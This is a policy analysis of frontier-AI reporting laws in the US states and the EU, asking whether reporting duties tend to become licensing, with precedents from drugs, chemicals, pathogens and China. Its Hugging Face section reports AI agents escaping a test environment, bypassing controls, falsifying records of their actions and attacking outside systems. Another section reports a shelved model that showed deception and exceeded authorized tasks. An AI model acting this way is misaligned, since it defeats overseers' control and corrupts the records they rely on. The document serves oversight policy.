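This schedule would usually have given officials months of warning. But suppose a company decided on April 20 to start a ten-week run on June 1. Its next notice would be due on July 15, when the run was more than half finished. If the bureau sent questions a week later, the answers would be due on August 21, 11 days after the run ended.

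The rule would have required companies to report the results of any red-team tests they had done, but not to do any testing. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The Defense Production Act keeps the survey answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy harms national defense, so outsiders can't judge how useful they were.

### What current laws collect

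The states have since taken a different approach, based mainly on published documents and incident reports. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps most of this, shortens the deadline for incident reports and adds a register of large developers.

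Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds an annual independent audit. No other state required one when Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The details of SB 315 given here come from the engrossed bill, which predates the signed text.

| System | Who must report | Main deadlines | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
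|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, January 2024 | Companies that officials identified | One survey | Commerce Department | Over |
| Proposed US rule, September 2024 | Companies planning a run above 10²⁶ operations or a very large cluster | Quarterly notice; answers in 30 days | Commerce Department | Never took effect |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Incidents in 15 days; internal-use summaries normally every three months | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
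| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Incidents in 72 hours; internal-use summaries as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Registration open; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California | Incidents in 72 hours; internal-use summaries as in California; yearly audit | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 |
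| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notice in two weeks; serious incidents "without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

All three states also give developers 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if an incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, the most precise incident deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a document that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have two to 15 days to make an initial report, depending on the harm. They also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of its release.

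The systems differ most in what officials learn before a model is released.

| System | Who is training? | How capable is the model? | Do safeguards work? | Are the weights secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey and proposed rule | Training plans; location and power of clusters | Results of the company's red-team tests | Measures taken in response to those tests | Physical and cybersecurity measures |
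| California | No notice before training | Summaries of the company's risk assessments | Published framework and steps taken to follow it | Published description, with redactions |
| New York | Names and owners of large developers, but no training plans | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois | As in New York | As in California | As in California, plus an audit of whether the company followed its framework | As in California, plus the audit |
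| EU | Notice of each covered model, with its compute | Test results and risk analysis | Description of safeguards and the evidence for them | Description of security measures |

Under these duties, no state would learn that a particular training run was about to start. New York will make it illegal for a large developer to build or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement identifies the company rather than the model. The EU gets earlier notice of individual models, at a compute threshold ten times lower. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, a power that CSIS contrasts with the fixed thresholds in US bills.

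The state laws rely on tests chosen by the developer to assess capability and safeguards. CSIS reports that California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it from the final texts. Developers must disclose only the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, so a company could comply by reporting that it involved none.

Illinois's auditors will have access to unredacted documents, but their job is to judge whether the developer complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements. They don't have to test the model. The developer can also remove trade secrets and security details from the copy of the audit it gives the state. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, so these audits can't inform a licensing law before then.

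A federal licensing agency would not automatically receive any of the state reports. California may forward incident reports to the federal government but has no stated authority to share the internal-use summaries, while New York may share both. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would give more states access to the reports but would not improve what companies put in them.

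New York could also require further reports, including more information after an incident. The final law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, gives the new office power to make such rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office made that hire in September. Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". The act's rulemaking clause mentions reporting and publication, not technical controls, so a kill-switch rule would probably need new legislation.

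In November New York opened registration and Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A licensing office would need people who can prosecute a company for a missing report and people who can judge whether a model is safe, because the two tasks take different skills.

### How California's reports return to lawmakers

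SB 53 requires three annual reports starting January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will send the governor and legislature an anonymized summary of critical safety incidents. The Attorney General will summarize whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology will recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

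In California, the legislature would still have to pass any amendment, and state agencies don't have to say whether the state should require approval for models, or even whether the definition of an incident is too narrow. New York and Illinois allow broader advice. Their annual reports, due from January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois, may recommend any update to the law, including a licensing requirement.

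California's legislators would find an empty incident report difficult to interpret, because it could mean that models behaved safely, that companies failed to notice problems, or that the problems fell outside the legal definition. The emergency office can send legislators individual reports without waiting for the annual summary, but it must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security.

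After OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, causing a public scandal, California began revising SB 53, its reporting law, before the first annual report was due. A state executive order called for amendments, including a new definition of critical safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group.

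### How the EU can restrict a model without licensing it

The AI Act does not require a company to apply for permission to release a general-purpose model. The provider notifies the AI Office, assesses and reduces the model's risks, keeps technical documentation and releases the model when it chooses. The Commission can then demand documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API or access to its source code.

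If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply with the act or reduce the risk. It can also make the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

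Reports on a model already on the market can therefore start a process that ends in a ban, even though its release required no license. The Commission has to justify intervening, and the model may remain available while it gathers evidence. The Commission can evaluate the model to check the provider's account, a power that California's emergency office lacks under SB 53. Withdrawing the model would not remove copies of the weights that users had already downloaded.

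### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack shows why the definition of an incident matters. During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and got onto the internet. LawAI says roughly 1,200 agents were involved, each a copy of a model working on its own, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents also bypassed the barriers between them, and some falsified records of their actions. An internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was mainly responsible, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on July 9, also took part.

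SB 53 was in force but might not have required a report of the attack. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The category for catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Nothing in LawAI's account meets these tests.

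The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The falsified records might qualify. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had been testing hacking. The behavior would also have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks a developer can't judge with confidence. If OpenAI had decided that the attack met this standard, it would have had 15 days to report it. If it had decided otherwise, California might have learned something from the next internal-use summary, but only if OpenAI had assessed the risk.

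SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and LawAI found no public evidence of whether the internal model exceeded that figure. New York and Illinois use the same threshold and definitions, so their 72-hour deadline would not have helped unless the attack qualified. The July text of the FRONTIER Act handles this type of case better because it counts loss of control as an incident even when nobody is hurt.

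The federal rule proposed in 2024 did not separately require companies to report incidents. If it had been in force, a company planning a large training run or computing cluster would have filed its notice by July 15. The bureau could then have asked about the safety of the company's models, but the answers would probably have arrived in the second half of August, much later than officials would have learned of the attack from the press.

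OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the AI Act clearly required it to. The act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly applied to Hugging Face, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

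The Commission has tried to fix this through its guidelines, which add serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, does the same and gives companies five days to report a breach after they become aware of it. LawAI argues that both should be read to cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, since their examples include a model copying out its own weights. This is a sensible reading of a law meant to inform regulators about systemic risk. But the guidelines and code don't bind the courts, and a company that wanted to stay silent could defend a narrower reading.

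The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. LawAI considers GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement the more natural basis for applying the act to the attack, and argues that a proper report then had to describe the internal model too. If only the internal model had taken part, the duty to report would have been much less certain, even though the attack on Hugging Face would have been the same.

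Two other cases suggest that companies may use this uncertainty. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded the registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A licensing authority that relied on the EU's incident reports could have learned of only one of the three attacks and underestimated how often OpenAI lost control of its agents.

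LawAI wants California to require reports of events that a company can observe, such as a model bypassing its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not harm follows. The requirement would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the compute threshold, and would extend to near misses. These changes would have made the Hugging Face attack plainly reportable. They could also produce many trivial reports, since an agent that ignores a minor restriction has technically bypassed a control. California would need either enough staff to sort the reports or a rule that separates minor failures from escapes.

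### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

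The main disclosure duty in California's SB 53 applies when a company releases a model, so OpenAI never had to publish a report on this model. The failed tests probably didn't count as a critical safety incident either, because the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. If OpenAI had used the model internally and assessed the catastrophic risk, a summary of that assessment could have reached the Office of Emergency Services within about three months, but it would not have had to include ordinary alignment tests.

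In the EU, the AI Office should have received notice of the model once OpenAI knew it would exceed 10²⁵ operations. That notice would have included the model's compute but not its test results. The Code of Practice ties the full model report to release on the EU market, and the model was never released there.

The abandoned federal rule would have served better here. It called for the red-team results of any covered model a company had developed, whether or not it was released. If OpenAI had finished the tests in September and listed the model in its October 15 notice, the Commerce Department could have had the results by late November. That would have been well after the news broke, but the department would have had the actual scores instead of a newspaper's description.

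A licensing authority would especially want the test results that led developers to shelve a model, because they show which failures a developer considers serious enough to stop a release. Reports that companies file only at release omit these results. If developers trained ten models and shelved three after bad tests, officials would receive seven reports, all on models the companies had judged fit to release. Officials would then have little evidence about which tests can identify an unsafe model.

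### Measuring models by compute or by perplexity

Officials also need a measure to decide which models deserve attention. Companies can estimate training compute in advance, but compute becomes a worse guide to a model's ability as training methods improve. LawAI expects models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to surpass today's best models soon.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

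Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes a passage the model has not seen and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

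Unlike compute, perplexity reflects better training methods. If a company finds a way to train an equally good predictor with half the operations, compute falls by half but perplexity stays the same. An outside tester with access to the model's probabilities can also check the score without knowing how the company trained the model. The company can't measure the final score before training, but it can usually forecast that score from smaller models.

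Regulators would have to standardize the test, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their perplexities are 2⁴, or 16, and about 9.2, even though they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character instead of per token removes this difference.

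Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

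A serious objection to using perplexity alone for a license is that two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network. A company could also make a model's score worse by fine-tuning the model to predict ordinary text badly while preserving its skill at useful tasks. Human performance doesn't provide an obvious limit either, since language models have for years been better than people at predicting the next token.

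Perplexity could still be useful in reports. Officials who saw perplexity improve greatly with little added compute would know that the company had found a better training method and that the compute threshold needed revision. Deciding whether to license a particular model would require direct tests of dangerous abilities, and neither compute nor perplexity measures the model's safeguards or the security of its weights.

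### What requires inspection

A licensing authority can't answer some of its questions from a company's report alone, even if the report is complete and honest. A company may write that its model couldn't break into a practice network, but the result depends on how many times the company tried and what tools it gave the model. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies are supposed to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. To check whether a company did so, an inspector would have to see the test setup and rerun part of the test.

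Reports can also be wrong about security, even when the company is sincere. A company might report that only 40 employees can access the model weights and that each needs two forms of identification. An inspector who tries to break in might find an old backup that anyone in the company can copy. The company may not have known the backup existed.

In the Hugging Face attack, some agents falsified the records of their own actions, so a report based on those records would have misled officials even if OpenAI had repeated them accurately. Investigators would need other evidence, such as network logs that the agents couldn't alter. LawAI recommends letting California's emergency office compel records and testimony, order developers to investigate specific questions, and examine systems with outside experts. Developers would have to preserve the evidence for five years.

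Companies may also have reasons to conceal bad results. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have government staff both test models and examine companies' safety practices. Testing can reveal that a company did nothing after its model crossed a danger threshold, and examiners can find out if the company skipped the test altogether. ARI compares the examiners to the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision teams at the largest banks.

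An inspector can confirm that a company followed its test plan but may still not know whether the test predicts real danger. Inspection does make it much harder for a company to get a license with results that nobody else can reproduce.

### Reporting on automated AI research

ARI proposes a reporting duty that current laws lack. It would cover companies that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report confidentially every quarter on how much of their research and development AI systems were doing. If this changed substantially between reports, they would have four business days to tell the government. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the proposal in October.

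ARI singles out this subject because automated research could speed up progress in every dangerous area and make safety standards obsolete before officials finish reviewing them. The evidence could also help settle whether AI that improves AI will cause runaway progress or stall. Companies now hold that evidence in systems they use internally and have reasons to keep private.

The main figure would be the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous work in each category of research. Companies would also report what fraction of this work people check, whether reviewers can stop a change before it takes effect, and whether they have enough time and information to judge it. Outsiders can't easily audit estimates such as the number of researcher hours AI replaces, so these estimates would only supplement the other figures.

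Suppose a company reports that agents used 30% of its research computing in one quarter and 60% in the next, while the share of the agents' work that people checked fell from 20% to 5%. Unchecked agent work would then have risen from 24% of research computing to 57%. Published tests of the company's latest model would not reveal this change, and an official who learned of it might reasonably ask whether the company could still notice an agent sabotaging the company's safety work.

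The share of computing power can also mislead. If agents become four times as efficient, they can do twice as much research with half the computing power, and the reported figure will fall while automation rises. A company could count work as supervised because an employee clicks "approve" on hundreds of changes an hour. ARI's questions about reviewers' time and information are meant to detect this, but examiners would have to watch the reviews or sample the records to know whether it was happening.

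ARI's proposal would not penalize a company merely for a truthful disclosure, but a worrying report could lead to an examination, tighter reporting duties and stricter safety standards in the next review. The government could stop dangerous work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. ARI does not propose a license for automated research, and officials would have little basis for writing one until companies had filed several quarters of comparable figures.

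## Whether reporting has led to licensing in other fields and in China

Governments have several times asked companies for information first and required permission later. In most of these cases, a disaster, a court ruling or a political bargain did more than the reports to bring about the change. Both sides of the AI debate can cite these cases, either as evidence that officials learn from reports what to license or as evidence that a small duty grows into a large one, but both readings assume that the reports caused the change.

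### Drugs and thalidomide

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new drug without testing it. The Massengill poisonings of 1937 led the U.S. Congress (1938) to pass the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which made companies file an application for each new drug. The application had to include the drug's ingredients, the manufacturing methods, the proposed label and full reports of the company's safety tests. It took effect 60 days after filing unless officials postponed it, to no later than 180 days after filing. After offering a hearing, officials could refuse the application if the drug looked unsafe or the company had tested it badly.

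The 1938 Act imposed more than a reporting duty, because the FDA could refuse an application. But a company didn't need an answer to start selling, so a drug could go on sale without anyone at the agency having read its application. According to FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*, the agency had received 13,000 applications by 1962, or about ten a week for 24 years.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) ended automatic approval of new drugs. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and the company could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to show that a drug worked.

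People usually credit this law to thalidomide. FDA historian John Swann recounts the events in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. A company called Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in much of the world. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA about a month earlier, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and she returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. The company complained to her superior, who supported her. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that some users had developed nerve damage, and she asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia independently linked the drug to babies born with missing or stunted limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

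The old procedure had therefore kept thalidomide off the American market, but patients still received it as an experimental drug. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, says companies could freely give qualified doctors experimental drugs that were labeled as such. The FDA had assumed that a few dozen doctors were testing thalidomide. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported that Merrell eventually put the number at 1,231. Swann says that 15,000 to 20,000 patients received the drug, including more than 600 pregnant women, and that about ten American babies were born with the defects as a result. Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented this harm, since Merrell never sold the drug, but a duty to report who was receiving it might have. AI laws that require information only at release have the same gap.

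Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over prices. Drug companies and the American Medical Association opposed the bill he introduced in 1961, and the White House did not support it. In July 1962 Kefauver's office leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post. The disaster gave the bill enough support to pass, and it became law in October, after Congress had removed most of its provisions on price competition.

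Information filed with the FDA under the 1938 law also helped to shape that law's successor. Kefauver told four fellow senators that the thalidomide files had convinced him to strengthen his bill, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Kefauver Alleges Inadequate Tests Of Thalidomide*. The files showed that Merrell had tested the drug only on rats and mice. In a British study, more than half the litters of rabbits given thalidomide had deformities. The final law let the FDA demand the results of animal tests before a company tried a new drug on people.

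The evidence of danger, however, came from doctors and medical journals, not the company's application. Senator Hubert Humphrey attributed the discovery to luck, since Kelsey had happened on a letter in one of the world's 4,000 medical journals. Before the scandal broke, companies had been filing applications for 24 years, and this had not led Congress to require approval.

### Forty years of chemical notices

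Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* explains that the company could go ahead if the agency didn't object, and didn't have to test the chemical's safety first. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. The EPA therefore often had to guess whether a new chemical was dangerous.

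The agency struggled to restrict chemicals already on sale because of the legal test it had to meet. McLean (2020), in *Three Years After*, describes how the EPA spent ten years reviewing a large body of studies on asbestos and in 1989 banned most products containing it. A federal appeals court overturned nearly all of the ban in 1991. The judges agreed that the EPA could use the act against asbestos, but said it had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk, because it had not properly weighed options such as warning labels. They also doubted that Congress meant companies to spend $200–300 million to save about seven lives. The EPA did not finish another rule restricting an existing chemical under the same section of the act until 2019. More reports would hardly have helped, since few substances had better-documented harms than asbestos.

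In 2016 Congress rewrote the act to require the EPA to reach a decision on each new chemical before a company can make it. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical. It must also issue an order when it has too little information to judge, so missing data, which used to help the company, now counts against it. The company can proceed without restrictions only if the agency finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk.

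This change passed the House by 403 votes to 12 without any single disaster forcing it. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, had pushed for the law. McLean describes its preemption rules as one of the major compromises behind it. They limited what states could do about chemicals the EPA had assessed but left many existing state rules in place. The law thus gave industry supporters more protection from new state restrictions and environmental advocates a stronger federal agency. Frontier developers facing reporting rules in several states might accept a similar trade, which would bring federal licensing closer regardless of what their reports contained.

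The new duty caused substantial problems, although McLean writes that many people had expected it to make little difference because the EPA already reviewed the notices. Officials who could once let a deadline pass now had to document a decision on every chemical, and opponents could challenge that decision in court. An AI agency that had read companies' reports for years could face the same difficulty when it first had to approve or refuse a model.

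### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria from a legitimate supplier. No law barred him from having them, so prosecutors charged him with fraud (Los Angeles Times, 2001). Congress responded in 1996 by telling health officials to regulate transfers of dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories that might send or receive them had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and get permission for each transfer. Most did not comply until 1998, when the CDC waived its fee.

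Laboratories that kept anthrax without transferring it did not have to report it. Ronald Atlas of the American Society for Microbiology told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2001) that his society had supported registering every laboratory that held these agents since 1999. Congress acted on the idea only after anthrax spores mailed to journalists and senators in the fall of 2001 killed five people.

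The attacks exposed how little the government knew. At a hearing that November, printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Germs, Toxins and Terror* (2002), Senator Dianne Feinstein complained that nobody could say how many laboratories had the agents. To find out which ones held the strain in the letters, the FBI used the CDC's register and transfer records, inventories subpoenaed from more than 100 laboratories, interviews and published papers, according to the National Academies' *Comparison of the Material in the Letters with Samples*. The records were incomplete and helped only after the deaths, when the FBI used them to identify 16 American laboratories, one of which turned out not to have the strain.

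Congress passed a law controlling possession of the agents in June 2002. Laboratories had to register, secure their stocks and submit to inspection, and staff who handled the agents had to pass a background check. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's official history (2023), laboratories on the old register had already named a responsible official and met the rules on safety, training and records, but they still had to apply again, mainly to satisfy the new security rules. Laboratories that had never registered had to meet all the requirements and could not work with the agents until officials approved them.

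This is a good example of one of Volokh's mechanisms, in which an earlier law makes a later one cheaper. But the register didn't persuade Congress to act. The information missing from it was a better argument for the new law than the information it contained.

The program had 521 registered organizations at the end of 2003 and 230 in 2024. These totals don't show how many of the organizations that left gave up useful research and how many just destroyed old samples they didn't need.

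### Registration and authorization in the EU

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, includes both reporting and licensing. Lawmakers adopted it in 2006 because the previous system barely covered older chemicals. About 100,000 substances had been on the market since before 1981 without any general duty to test them, and governments had chosen only about 140 for full assessment.

Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Larger quantities require more test data. The company can't sell the substance without registering it, but officials don't have to find it safe first.

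Only a short list of substances requires authorization. Officials identify substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in the body. They then decide which to put on the authorization list first, giving priority to those that are particularly persistent and toxic, widely used or sold in large volumes. After a cutoff date, a company can use a listed substance only if the European Commission authorizes that use or the law exempts it. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, and the authorization list has about 60 entries.

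The registrations help officials rank substances because they list each substance's volume and uses. Evidence of danger sometimes predated them. The agency published its first list of candidates in October 2008, two years before the first major registration deadline, so it had to rely mostly on older research.

REACH is weak evidence that reporting makes licensing more likely, because lawmakers adopted both at once. It is better evidence for the claim, made by supporters of reporting, that information can keep licensing narrow. An AI law could copy the design by requiring every frontier developer to report and stating in advance which findings would put a model on a list of those that need approval.

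### How filing became permission in China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), created a registry in March 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or posts a user sees. The government did not publish full details, so the Carnegie Endowment (2022) pieced together how the registry worked from the online instruction manual. The rules covered services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A company had to file within ten working days of starting the service, giving its name, the type of algorithm, where it was used and a self-assessment. It also had to carry out a security assessment. Since the service could already be running when the company filed, the registry looked like record-keeping.

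Rules on synthetic images, audio and text followed in late 2022 with nearly the same duties. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft for generative AI that would have required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought it might be impossible for chatbots to meet that requirement. The final measures, issued in July, were more lenient. They again required a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 rules, so the text alone gave little reason to expect registration to change.

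In practice the procedure became far more demanding. The fullest account comes from a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who studied Chinese documents and interviewed several lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. The lawyers described two parallel systems. The original filing was still mostly a formality, and for many products it was enough. A chatbot or image generator open to the public usually had to go through a second procedure:

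1. The company submitted its security assessment, user agreement, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
2. It gave provincial officials accounts so that they could try the model before launch.
3. Officials, or outside testers working for them, examined the model's answers.
4. If they were not satisfied, the company adjusted the model and tried again, sometimes over several rounds.
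5. Once officials accepted the filing, the company could offer the model to the public.

The accounts conflicted on some points, such as whether the company or the CAC started the second procedure and whether provincial offices tested models or only forwarded documents. The process also changed from month to month. The lawyers agreed that the tests focused on the model's output, especially politically sensitive content. Officials did not publish the tests.

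Specialists disagree about whether this is licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a scholar of Chinese regulation, cited lawyers who observed that many companies only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a license. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, concluded that officials had treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's conclusion for products open to the public, since officials could test a model before launch and keep it offline. Zhang's description fits the written rules better, and it probably fits products that went through only the ordinary filing.

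China's filing requirement for public chatbots is in practice a licensing requirement, but officials have a legal reason to prefer the word "filing". Under the Administrative License Law of 2003, a ministry generally can't create a new license through its own rules, and the generative AI measures are such rules.

The published numbers are not enough to judge how strict the officials are. By August 2024 the CAC had accepted 190 models, but it does not publish refusals, and a company that falls short can keep trying. In May of that year, the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models, of which about 45% were registered. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have intended to release them. If none of those 60 were registered, the share among the other 245 would be about 56%. The remaining unregistered models could have been waiting, under revision or meant only for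 business customers.

There is no evidence in these accounts that the registry's contents led to the stricter system. Officials could not have learned what a chatbot would say from filings about video recommendations. The technology had changed with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and a model that writes its own answers is harder to censor than a feed of existing posts. Carnegie describes control of information as a central goal of all three sets of rules. The registry did give officials a procedure they could make more demanding without a new law. One of the lawyers told Bit Wise that practice had come first and that formal rules might follow.

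Opponents of licensing in the United States have begun citing the Chinese registry. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), an opinion article for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the registry much as Sheehan does, then argues that government review of American models would inevitably become a tool of political power. China's experience makes that danger credible but can't show that it is inevitable. The CAC wrote the rules, ran the registry and already had broad power over online services, and companies rarely challenge it in court. An American agency that refused to accept a complete filing would risk losing a lawsuit if the law gave it no power to refuse. That protection depends on companies being willing to sue, and companies that needed the government's goodwill might not be.

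The Chinese system could also loosen. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full review only for high-risk models. In August 2024 its director promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. But the government has continued to write rules for particular technologies. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists measures on labeling AI-generated content and on AI services that imitate people.

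### Reports without licenses, and licenses without reports

The US Toxics Release Inventory has remained a reporting system for 40 years. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release, and the EPA publishes the figures. The inventory doesn't require companies to get permission for releases, although other laws may. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list had fallen by nearly half by the end of the 1990s. Some of the decline came from changes in how companies estimated their releases, but public embarrassment probably contributed too.

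The inventory's data helped to pass a separate law that required permits, though the inventory itself stayed as it was. Its first figures, published in 1989, showed that factories were putting more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. Supporters of a stricter air pollution law used these figures in Congress. In 1990 Congress ordered the EPA to set standards for 189 pollutants and required large sources to get operating permits.

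Dietary supplements are a closer counterexample, because their regulation began with a notice much like the one for chemicals. Since 1994, a company has had to send the FDA safety information at least 75 days before selling a supplement with certain new ingredients. The FDA can object and act against an unsafe product, but the company doesn't need its approval. Congress added a duty to report serious injuries in 2006, but it still doesn't require FDA approval for supplements, as it does for drugs.

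Civilian nuclear power was licensed without an earlier reporting stage. Congress made reactors a government monopoly in 1946, then in 1954 let private companies own them, but only with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. There had been no private power reactors to report on, and officials had learned about reactors by building and running the government's own. An agency that licensed frontier AI would not have that experience, so the nuclear case doesn't show that it could skip the reports. Aviation also had federal licensing without an earlier federal reporting duty. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced licenses for pilots and certificates for aircraft, partly because manufacturers and airlines thought safer flying would bring them customers.

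| Field | First duty | Later control | What drove the change | Role of the collected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | 1938: application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted | 1962: FDA approval | Thalidomide and a bill already before Congress | Helped to shape the rules on animal tests |
| US chemicals | 1976: notice before manufacture | 2016: required EPA finding | Weak federal law and a bargain over state rules | Small; most notices lacked safety tests |
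| US pathogens | 1996: registration and permission for transfers | 2002: control of possession | The anthrax letters | Its gaps supported the new law; the old register eased the change |
| EU chemicals | 2006: registration | Authorization for a short list, under the same law | Lawmakers planned both steps | Helps officials choose substances |
| Generative AI in China | 2022: filing after launch | 2023: testing and acceptance before launch | New technology and control of information | No known role; the registry supplied a procedure |
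| US toxic releases | 1986: yearly public reports | No license under the inventory | Does not apply | Public pressure; support for the 1990 air law |
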